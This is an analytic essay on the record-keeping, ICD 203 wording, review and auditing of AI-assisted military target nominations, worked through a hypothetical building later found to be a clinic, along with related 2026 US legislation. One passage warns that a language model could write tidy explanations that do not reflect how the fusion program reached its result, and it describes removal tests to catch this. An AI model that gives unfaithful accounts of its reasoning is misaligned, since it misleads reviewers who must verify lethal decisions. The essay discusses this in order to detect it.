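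R6 needs dates as well. The clinic may have closed years ago, or the enemy may have posted the listing to protect a headquarters. If enemies learn that US staff search public listings, false listings will become more common and the ratio will move towards 1. A listing that was online long before the conflict is harder to dismiss as a trick. The Minab school had had an online presence for years, according to Just Security.

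Software can reduce the work such searches take. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. But a program can search only the systems it can reach, and at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and the move to MARS is years behind schedule. Until somebody connects these systems, the record should list the ones that nobody searched. A person has to maintain the master list, because a program can't flag a missed database that it has no record of.

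A search log for Building 14 could look like this, with invented dates:

| Place | Question | Date searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | Is the building listed? | 12 May 2026 | No. Nobody has updated the list for this district since 2022 |
| Public maps and websites | What is at this address? | 12 May 2026 | A clinic (R6), first listed in 2021 |
| Satellite images since R5 | Have the walls, entrances or grounds changed? | Not searched | No analyst available |
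| Imagery analysts' remarks | Has anyone noted a change of use? | Not searched | No connection to the fusion software |

From the log, a reviewer knows to request a comparison of the images and the imagery analysts' remarks before deciding. These might also support the nomination if the enemy took over the building after 2021. Whoever reads the remarks should look for mentions of physical changes as well as the word "clinic".

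When somebody overrides a warning, the record also needs the person's name, the time and the reason. This could matter legally because, according to Just Security, US practice judges an attack partly by whether the commander reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Based on the preliminary inquiry, Just Security concluded that a mistake caused by old data would fall well short of the intent needed for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Torpey reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by acting recklessly.

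The reported warnings make it harder to defend the strike as an ordinary mistake, but they were about old data, and no public account shows that the commanders who approved the strike knew the building was a school. An override entry would record which warning a commander had seen and the reason the commander gave for going ahead.

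## Wording the judgement under ICD 203

The corrections have lowered the probability that Building 14 is a command post from 0.976 to 0.348. A reviewer who sees only the latest figure can't tell which facts it depends on or how easily it might change again. Somebody has to explain that in a few sentences, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, gives US intelligence analysts rules for writing them. The rules bind the intelligence agencies when they write analytic products, so targeting staff at a combatant command would probably be adopting them by choice.

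### Amendments since 2015

ODNI first issued ICD 203 in June 2007 and replaced it on 2 January 2015. Two later technical amendments left the standards unchanged. One made the analytic ombuds, who handles analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, more independent. That amendment is dated 21 January 2022, which can't be right because it cites a memorandum signed on 22 August of that year. McMahon dates it 21 December 2022, which matches ODNI's file name.

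The other amendment requires annual training in the standards. The published copy is undated but probably comes from 2023. Congress ordered the training on 23 December 2022 and gave agencies 180 days to set it up, according to the legal text in Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*.

The directive still appears to be in force. When Congress revised the training law in December 2025, it referred to ICD 203 "or any successor directive", according to the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Federation of American Scientists lists no successor. ODNI's archived list includes ICD 203, but a notice there says the intelligence agencies' policies are under review, so a new version may come.

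### Nine standards for one building

ODNI expects analysts to apply the nine tradecraft standards in a way that suits a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. The table shows how the standards might apply to a single nomination.

| Standard | Use in one nomination |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | Full |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | Full |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Full |
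| 4. Analyse alternatives | Full, though one good alternative may be enough |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | Slight. Broader implications belong in longer analysis |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | Full. The main message comes first, and contrary information appears |
| 7. Explain changes in judgement | Only if somebody has assessed the building before |
| 8. Make accurate judgements | Clear wording now. Staff can measure accuracy only over many nominations |
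| 9. Use visual information where it helps | Limited to a map or image. Charts of trends suit longer analysis |

*Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) found that 108 intelligence professionals strongly endorsed every part of ICD 203.

The standard on sources lists "age and continued currency of information" among the factors analysts may need to describe, so an analyst following it would have mentioned R5's age from the start. The standard also covers methods, so the analyst should explain that the fusion program multiplied likelihood ratios and name whoever chose those ratios. McMahon suggests that "methodologies" could include an AI tool's role, but points out that analysts may not know which of the findings they rely on came from such a tool.

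### Seven terms for probability

Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms. The table lists both sets and shows where the four Building 14 totals fall on the scale.

| Term | Equivalent | Probability | Building 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 0.348, after a search finds the clinic |
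| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 0.727, without the old database entry |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 0.930, with R1 and R2 as one source |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 0.976, the first total |

A programmer has to settle details that a human writer could ignore. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". There is no term for a probability above 99%, which is a sensible limit for judgements about a building the writer has never entered.

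The same term can also cover very different error rates. If staff approved 340 nominations a day and called each one "very likely", between 17 and 68 of them would be wrong, depending on where their probabilities fell in the range.

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. For target nominations, the set with "likely" is safer because the other set shares some words with the Admiralty code, so a reviewer could find the same word used with two meanings in one file. For example, "improbable" means 20–45% in ICD 203, but it is also the label of an Admiralty 5, which the STIX table converts to 10.

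Readers interpret such words differently even without a second scale to confuse them. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA's senior estimators, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. One study Icard cites found an even wider spread for "probable". A fixed scale helps only if readers know it, and an officer looking at a map symbol may not have the table at hand. The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the term. ICD 203 requires the term but doesn't forbid adding the number. "Unlikely (about 35%)" is better than "0.348", because three decimal places suggest a precision that invented or estimated ratios can't support.

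### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

A degree of likelihood describes how probable a claim is, while a confidence level, such as "high confidence", describes how strong the basis for the judgement is. ICD 203 does not allow analysts to put both in the same sentence. A hurried reader could easily take "We have low confidence that Building 14 is unlikely to be a command post" to mean that the building probably is one.

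Researchers at the National Intelligence University traced the history of the problem in a paper released by ODNI (2024), using information up to April 2019. The 2007 version of ICD 203 called for confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Putting likelihood and confidence in one sentence confused senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, ordered separate statements for some products, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all analytic products. The researchers found that the confusion continued and set out four options: better guidance, a more rigorous concept of confidence, a replacement for it, or no change.

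They also describe a 1976 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency in which analysts gave a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency discontinued the trial, but a target file needs a similar record, and the percentage and letter would fit easily into two fields on a reviewer's screen.

Likelihood and confidence are related. The researchers call it nonsensical to predict an invasion as almost certain and then express low confidence in the prediction. A fusion program can easily produce this combination. The probability for Building 14 began at 0.976, or "almost certain", although two of its five items of evidence might have shared a source and another was seven years old. An analyst who knew this should have lowered the probability instead of attaching a warning to it. Staff could therefore treat an extreme likelihood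 term paired with low confidence as a reason to repeat the calculation before anyone reviews the nomination.

### What confidence could mean for a machine

Developers often call a classifier's score its confidence, so a screen might show R4 as "91% confidence". This isn't confidence in the ICD 203 sense, because the score would still be 0.91 if nobody had ever tested the classifier.

ODNI allows analysts to base confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. A program that multiplies ratios does not understand the topic, but it can measure how much its result changes when an input changes. The table shows these changes for the result of 0.348.

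| Change to the calculation | Probability | Term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.348 | Unlikely |
| R1 has a ratio of 2 instead of 4 | 0.211 | Unlikely |
| Prior odds are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9 | 0.545 | Roughly even chance |
| Prior odds are 1 to 99 | 0.046 | Almost no chance |
| Half the buildings have changed use since R5, so its ratio is about 2.7 | 0.587 | Likely |

A staff could use such a table to assign confidence levels. Confidence would be high if no reasonable change to a single input altered the term, moderate if the term moved one step, and low if it moved further. Building 14 would get low confidence because two of the changes move its term two steps.

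The rule has a serious gap because it tests only what is already in the calculation. Removing any one of the five items from the first total, 0.976, never moves the term by more than one step, so a staff that tested only the items would have reported moderate confidence without knowing about the clinic. An analyst should therefore review the program's result along with the log of searches that nobody carried out, and then choose the confidence level.

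Jackisch (2026), of the methodology lab at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, uses confidence differently. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* proposes that confidence should determine how far an analyst may depart from a base rate, which is how often a claim is true in comparable cases. The simplest version is a weighted average of the base rate and the analyst's own estimate. If the base rate is 10%, the analyst's estimate is 50% and confidence justifies a weight of one half, the result is 30%.

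Moving an estimate towards the base rate is good practice for an analyst who has formed an overall impression of a case. Doing this to Building 14's total of 0.348 would be a mistake, because the calculation started from a base rate of 10% and the adjustment would count it twice.

### Assumptions and the best alternative

ICD 203 defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When a machine supplies the information, analysts need to separate it carefully from the judgements they draw from it. It is a fact that the classifier reported vehicles at Building 14, but the conclusion that vehicles were there is a judgement, because in clear weather the classifier also reports vehicles in 10% of cases where there are none.

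Analysts must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. The most important assumptions in this example are that one building in ten is a command post and that R5 deserves no weight. Neither comes from a report, so neither would appear in a list of endnotes. McMahon adds that an AI tool should keep its assumptions consistent throughout a project and revise them when new information arrives. If the statement for Building 14 treats R1 and R2 as one source in the first paragraph, it can't cite R2 as confirmation in the third paragraph.

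An analysis of alternatives compares different explanations of the same evidence. ODNI considers it particularly important when an unlikely event could have serious consequences. This applies even to the 0.976, because a one in 41 chance of attacking a clinic is serious enough to address in a sentence.

The best alternative explanation is that Building 14 is a former military building now in civilian use. This explains R5, which may have been correct seven years ago, and explains R6 better than the nomination does. Passing troops could account for the radio and the vehicles. Only the informant's report counts clearly against this explanation, and the informant may be describing the past.

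The analyst can't attach one of the seven likelihood terms to the possibility that the building is in civilian use, because the program compared only "command post" with "not a command post". The 0.652 probability that the building is not a command post also covers barracks, depots and everything else. To get a probability for civilian use, somebody would have to add it as a separate possibility.

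### The statement written twice

As a bare score, the nomination would read:

> Building 14, military command post: 0.348

Written to the standard, it could read:

> Building 14 is unlikely to be a military command post (about 35%). We have low confidence in the basis for this judgement, because it depends heavily on our assumptions and nobody has checked satellite images for a change of use. An informant who is usually reliable, but whose access to the building is unclear, reported a command post there, and a partner service's report comes from the same informant. A receiver located a military radio nearby, and an image classifier reported military vehicles at the building. A public listing gives a clinic at the address. We assume that one in ten buildings of this kind is a command post. If the true share is one in 100, there is almost no chance that this building is one. We give no weight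 to a database entry reading "military" that nobody has checked for seven years. If half the buildings in the area have kept their use since then, a command post is likely. The best alternative is a former military building now in civilian use, which would explain the old entry and the clinic listing, but not the informant's report, unless that report is out of date. New public entrances in recent images would support this alternative, and a recent first-hand description of a headquarters inside would count against it. We first calculated that a command post was almost certain, but we had counted one informant twice, relied on the old entry and left out the clinic.

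The statement takes about a minute to read, so one person would need nearly six hours to read 340 of them. That is a long time, but a reviewer who reads only the first paragraph will still know the judgement, the confidence and the missing check.

### Statements that a language model writes

A language model could write the longer statement in seconds, but it could also write an equally tidy one that has little to do with how the fusion program reached its result. For example, it might write that the judgement depends mainly on imagery. A reviewer would find this plausible, even though R1 has a larger likelihood ratio than R4 and the clinic listing has a greater effect than either.

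McMahon recommends explainable-AI principles, one of which is that an explanation must correctly reflect the process behind the output. Testers can check this by removing an input, such as R4, and repeating the calculation. Without R4, the odds fall from 4.8:9 to 1.6:9, which gives a probability of 0.151. A faithful statement would then omit the vehicles and change "unlikely" to "very unlikely". If the new text still reads "unlikely", the model is not following the calculation.

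For a calculation this simple, developers can avoid most of the problem by having ordinary code insert the term, the percentage and the weight of each item, and using the model only to make the sentences readable. For a trained fusion model, the statement should report the results of the removal tests and omit reasons that nobody can verify.

Confidence levels and alternative judgements are easier to fake. The university's researchers noticed that most intelligence products seem to default to "moderate" confidence, and a model trained on them could well do the same. A model asked for an alternative will also nearly always supply one, even if nobody has compared it with the evidence. McMahon wants the tool to explain why the alternative is weaker than the main judgement, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. An analyst can check an explanation that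 specific against the file.

Someone still has to do the checking. Edmondson's *Judgment Under tempo* warns that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, usually without an immediate error to reveal the problem. McMahon cites studies in which many office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. He proposes adding a clause to ICD 203 that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Neither technical amendment includes this clause. A targeting staff could adopt the idea without waiting for ODNI by having a named analyst personally write the sentence on confidence and leaving that field blank until then.

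## Reviewing a nomination and auditing the records

The full statement for Building 14 takes a minute to read. The reviewer who must then decide whether the nomination goes forward has legal duties and little time. An auditor, who has more time, later checks many records to find out whether the grades, probabilities and reviews can be trusted.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 applies a similar presumption to schools, houses and other normally civilian objects.

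States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The search log for Building 14 records that nobody compared the satellite images because no analyst was available. If an analyst would have been free the next morning and the attack wasn't urgent, a commander would struggle to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but for years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt. The July 2023 revision says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Neither the Protocol nor the manual gives a percentage. Building 14 should fail under both at about 35%. Lawyers could disagree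 about the earlier figure of 72.7%, from before anyone found the clinic, although the remaining doubt seems substantial.

Medical facilities lose their protection only if somebody uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning goes unheeded. So a reviewer who concluded that the building held both a working clinic and a headquarters couldn't approve the attack on the probability alone.

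These duties fall on people, whatever software they use. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

### Four checks in ten minutes

A reviewer with ten minutes can't reread every source, so the order of the checks matters. The table applies four checks to the first version of the Building 14 file, which gave 0.976.

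| Check | Finding | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|
| What is the oldest decisive item? | R5, which nobody has checked for seven years | 0.889 |
| How many distinct origins are there? | R1 and R2 come from one informant | 0.727 |
| What evidence points the other way? | R6, the clinic listing | 0.348 |
| Which items have no grade? | R5, already set aside, and R6 | 0.348 |

An item is decisive if removing it changes the likelihood term. Without R3, the first total would be 0.952, still "almost certain". Removing any one of the other four items, of which R5 is the oldest, would lower the term to "very likely". Software can identify the decisive items before the reviewer opens the file.

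The reviewer might spend one minute on the oldest item, two on the origins, five on contrary evidence, one on ungraded items and one on writing down the decision. Contrary evidence gets the most time because the reviewer has to read the search log as well as the items, and may have to ask for another search. Checking for ungraded items doesn't change the figure here, but it shows that R6 still needs a grade. R4 needs no letter grade because the record gives its error rates.

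A reviewer with only one minute should read the contrary evidence first, because a clinic can make an attack unlawful even if every other item is sound. The reviewer also needs to be able to return a nomination with a question, not just approve or reject it. For Building 14, the reviewer would ask whether recent images show new public entrances.

### How long reviewers take

The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

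The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. Both accounts of Lavender could be partly true, because hurried officers can treat a database as a list of approved targets. Time-stamped review logs would show how long officers spent on their reviews, but the military hasn't published any.

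No comparable figure is public for American reviewers. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). If the same staff had reviewed all of them that day, each target would have received a tenth of the review time it would have had before Maven. But many were probably on file already, so the daily count alone doesn't give the time per target.

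The workload of proper review is easier to estimate. The next table assumes ten minutes per nomination and six hours of reviewing per shift. For comparison, the last column uses the 20 seconds per nomination reported for Lavender.

| Nominations a day | Staff hours at 10 minutes | Reviewers needed | Staff hours at 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, a hypothetical staff | 33 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 340, the average rate of strikes in Iran | 57 | 10 | 1.9 |
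| 1,000, the first day in Iran | 167 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 5,000, Maven's reported capacity | 833 | 139 | 28 |

Six reviewers, or even 28, is a small number for a command fighting a war. A staff can also do much of the work in advance. Ten reviewers could check all 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign in about 36 working days, then recheck only what had changed. Review is harder to staff for mobile targets, and for a system that really does nominate 5,000 targets a day.

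A command short of reviewers could spend one minute on every file and another 20 on each flagged file. If software flagged 60 of 200 nominations, the total review time would fall from 33 hours to about 23. But this saving depends on the flags. Building 14 would get the longer review because of its old database entry, while a file with fresh, well-graded items and no search for contrary evidence might pass in a minute, so "not searched" should also count as a flag.

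### Accepting the machine's answer

More time helps only if reviewers use it to think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, had people identify enemies and civilians from briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

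Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received sound suggestions from a language model scored about 85% on diagnosis, while those who received some suggestions with planted errors scored about 73%. None of the participants in either experiment were targeting staff, who may be more sceptical but also more tired.

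One remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI tool's advice with designs that made users wait for the advice, ask for it, or commit to their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users liked them least. For Building 14, the screen could hide the 0.976 until the reviewer had read the items and chosen one of the seven likelihood terms. If the reviewer chose "likely" and the program's figure meant "almost certain", the reviewer would have a specific difference to resolve.

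The same design would give auditors useful data, because the record would contain the reviewer's opinion from before the software could influence it.

### Sources the reviewer can't see

Some reviewers lack clearance for part of the file. Suppose R3, the intercept, is Top Secret and the reviewer is cleared only for Secret. The software can calculate the result with and without R3. Leaving it out lowers the current probability from 0.348 to 0.211, but both figures fall in the range for "unlikely", so this reviewer can decide without seeing the intercept.

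When the hidden item does change the term, someone with the right clearance has to examine it and answer set questions in the record about when the receiver picked up the signal, whether the item shares an origin with any other, and whether it supports the exact claim in the nomination. The reviewer would see the answers and the name of whoever gave them. If nobody with clearance is available, the reviewer should use the lower figure.

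Hidden evidence against a nomination needs a stricter rule. If the only proof of a working clinic were a Top Secret report, a reviewer who didn't know about it would see a total of 0.727 instead of 0.348. Staff can withhold the report's content, but the record must show that the report exists, and the software must include its effect on the total. If a service won't allow this, someone cleared to read the whole file should make the decision instead of the uncleared reviewer.

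### What the inspector general found

Reviewers also need training in the standards, and somebody has to check that they apply them. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined US Cyber Command and the intelligence centres of the Army, Marine Corps and Navy. All four had programmes for applying ICD 203, but during the COVID-19 pandemic none of them trained new analysts in the directive's tradecraft standards. Respondents to a survey that the inspector general cites named gaps in this training as their biggest tradecraft problem.

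The three service centres ran the review boards that ICD 203 requires, in which staff score finished products against the standards. Cyber Command had not held one since March 2020. This broke no rule, because combatant commands are not members of the intelligence community and the Pentagon did not formally require them to hold such boards.

The standards do extend to the combatant commands. A Pentagon instruction and the joint intelligence doctrine both state that all-source analysis, which combines several kinds of intelligence, should comply with ICD 203. Analysts at these commands who assess a target from several sources therefore have less freedom to ignore the standards than the directive alone would suggest. In 2023, however, nobody was required to check whether they followed the standards, even though their headquarters choose targets.

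The inspector general recommended giving the combatant commands guidance on review programmes, and training the senior staff who review junior analysts' work in ICD 203. Officials agreed to both. An evaluation from December 2018 had already recommended a common body of knowledge for new analysts that included ICD 203, and the Pentagon was still drafting the relevant policy in 2023. An auditor of target nominations should therefore first ask when each reviewer was last trained.

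### Whether raters agree

Auditors who score records against ICD 203 can use ODNI's own rating scale. The 26-page guide to the scale isn't public, but van Gelder, who worked on the SWARM Project, an academic study of intelligence analysis, describes it in a blog post. Raters score eight of the nine standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) and use words instead of a number for the ninth, the accuracy of judgements. Two raters agree on a result, and a third checks it.

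*Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) tested whether raters reach similar scores. According to van Gelder's summary, single raters agreed poorly, but combining the scores of three who worked independently gave reasonable agreement. ODNI's procedure also uses three people, though they confer. Another study by the project found that ratings on the scale broadly matched its own members' assessments. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers set the standard themselves. Neither study shows how the scale performs on real products inside the agencies.

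Raters in the first study also thought the scale encouraged box-ticking. It is much easier to check that a product separates assumptions from judgements somewhere than to work out which assumptions it depends on, so a tired rater may reward the appearance of rigour. Some standards overlap. Arguing well for one explanation usually means comparing it with others, so a product that ignores the alternatives could lose marks twice, or hardly any if the rater is lenient.

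Adding up the scores makes this worse. The eight numbered standards are worth up to 24 points. A file on Building 14 that scored 3 on everything except alternatives, where it scored 0, would get 21, or 88%, even if nobody had considered that the building might be a clinic. Van Gelder discusses a better rule, credited to Mark Burgman, which sets a minimum for the essential standards. For target nominations, those should include sources, alternatives and logic, while a missing map should lower the score only slightly.

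Van Gelder also suggests looking for specific faults instead of confirming every virtue. This suits auditors of nominations, who can repeat the reviewer's four checks and record which faults the reviewer missed. A 5% sample of 200 nominations a day would be ten files. If three auditors each spent 20 minutes on every file, the work would take ten staff hours a day. The sample should be random and include rejected nominations, because reviewers can wrongly reject nominations as well as wrongly approve them.

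Auditors can also plant faults. They could copy 50 old files, insert a duplicate source or remove a contrary item in each, and mix the copies into the review queue. If reviewers caught 30, the detection rate would be 60%. The system would need to reliably block planted files from any real target list.

### Testing grades against outcomes

Well-kept records are of little use if the probabilities in them are wrong. Auditors can check the probabilities by comparing them with outcomes, as testers do with a classifier's scores. If 100 nominations are each given a probability of about 0.93 and that figure is accurate, usually between 88 and 98 of them will be correct. A count of 80 would show that the program is overconfident.

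The Brier score is a common measure for individual forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and lower scores are better. If Building 14 turns out not to be a command post, the first total scores 0.976², or 0.953, and the corrected one scores 0.348², or 0.121. Auditors should use the figure the reviewer saw at the time of the decision, so that a staff can't improve its scores by correcting files after the attack.

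Checking Admiralty grades requires testing each claim separately. If the building was a clinic all along, R1 was false, but R3 may still have been right that a military radio transmitted nearby. Scoring both as failures would count someone else's mistaken inference against a reliable receiver. A few hundred such checks would give a service its own figure for how often B2 reports are true, to replace the captains' 81%.

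It is hard to find out whether a nomination was correct, and strikes are a poor way to do it. An explosion can destroy the evidence of what a building was for. The attacker usually can't visit the site, and the staff who chose the target often judge the result. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first said the strike had stopped a bomb attack, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had investigated, so an auditor who recorded the outcome after one week would have recorded a success.

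The Kabul strike drew unusual attention. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Shamsi (2022) cites a *New York Times* investigation that found basic flaws in how the Pentagon dismissed claims of civilian casualties. Even a completed inquiry may be of little use to outsiders. Just Security describes two mistaken strikes on civilian cars, and officials withheld the investigation report on one of them as classified.

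Missing outcomes can leave the error rate almost unknown. Suppose investigators can establish the truth for only 30 of 100 strikes, and find that 27 hit what the nomination described. The accuracy rate for those 30 is 90%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 27%, if the other 70 were all wrong, to 97%, if they were all right. The 90% is a fair estimate for the whole group only if the resolved cases resemble the rest, and they may not, since journalists and families pursue the worst errors.

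The Pentagon has also cut the staff who could find out. By the end of 2024 it had hired more than 160 people to reduce and assess civilian harm, many of whom worked in the targeting process, according to research reported by Just Security. In May 2026 lawmakers cited an inspector general's finding that the department had begun to shut down the programme despite a legal duty to maintain it, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly said the staff at Central Command had gone "from ten down to one", according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*.

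A better test would happen before any strike. A service could pick nominations at random, including rejected ones, and direct a new source at each without telling the collectors what was in the file. For Building 14, that might mean a week of imagery of who enters and leaves. This test also produces errors, but it covers nominations that nobody attacks, and a mistake wastes surveillance time instead of killing people. Captured sites and documents can later provide more evidence of whether nominations were correct.

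### Box-ticking and findable errors

A sceptic could say that this paperwork would make weak nominations look credible. The first version of the Building 14 file could have had five citations, a grade or error rate for most items, and a probability to three decimal places, yet its conclusion was probably wrong. A hurried reviewer might trust that file more than a bare symbol on a map. Just Security warns that human oversight can become "a procedural formality" if operators lose the skill and confidence to question the software.

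The danger is greatest where reviews are shortest. Nobody can use a record in 20 seconds, so its main effect would be reassurance. Even when a fault is visible, people may not act on it. Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data before Minab.

But without a record, nobody could have corrected the Building 14 nomination. The date on R5, the informant's identifier and the search log each exposed an error that the 0.976 did not show. After an attack, they would also help an investigator establish whether the informant, the database, the program or the reviewer was at fault, and find other nominations with the same fault. I think this is the stronger argument, provided that the record takes reviewers little time and lets them send a nomination back.

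A command can test whether that holds by measuring the share of planted faults that reviewers catch with and without the record. If the record doesn't raise that share, the command should drop the extra fields.

Designers can also make box-ticking less tempting. They should allow "unknown" and "not searched" as entries that lead to a question, because staff who must fill every field to proceed will enter something even when they don't have the information.

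### Proposals to Congress

CNN reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 replied, in effect, that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several proposals would require human oversight by law, including a bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), but they differ in how much documentation they would require.

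The clause closest to an evidence record is in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Kelly introduced in June. It would require military AI to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an attack. The bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to software that only nominates targets. But it requires these records only "to the maximum extent practicable" and doesn't define target selection data, so a developer could argue that a score, a model version and the reviewer's click were enough.

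The main legislation is the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate committee's draft would require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also have the Pentagon keep a repository of AI failures and train staff to question and override AI outputs, according to Just Security.

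The House version would do more for traceability. It would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which includes machine target nominations. The revised directive would require these systems to be auditable and traceable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension to planning and target selection a "big change."

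By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defence authorization bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which suggests a negotiated compromise, so the final wording may differ from the summer's drafts.

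Just Security finds that the Senate bills give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI. The bills also don't specify how much time a reviewer needs. Congress could close the first gap with one sentence requiring the military to keep, for each nomination, the evidence items with their sources, grades and dates, the method of combining them, the searches for contrary evidence, and the reviewer's actions. A minimum review time would be harder to write into law, because ten minutes is too long when a missile launcher is about to fire and too short for a building with a clinic at its address. Requiring commands to log and report their review times would be more practical.

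Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and that developers should demonstrate oversight and explainability before they win a contract. This argument applies strongly to lineage, since a program that discards source identifiers during fusion can't recover them later for an auditor.

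Kelly's bill would also create an incident repository modelled on aviation safety reporting. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. If a reviewer stopped the nomination of Building 14 because of the clinic, that could count as a reportable incident, and auditors would learn of the error even though no strike took place.
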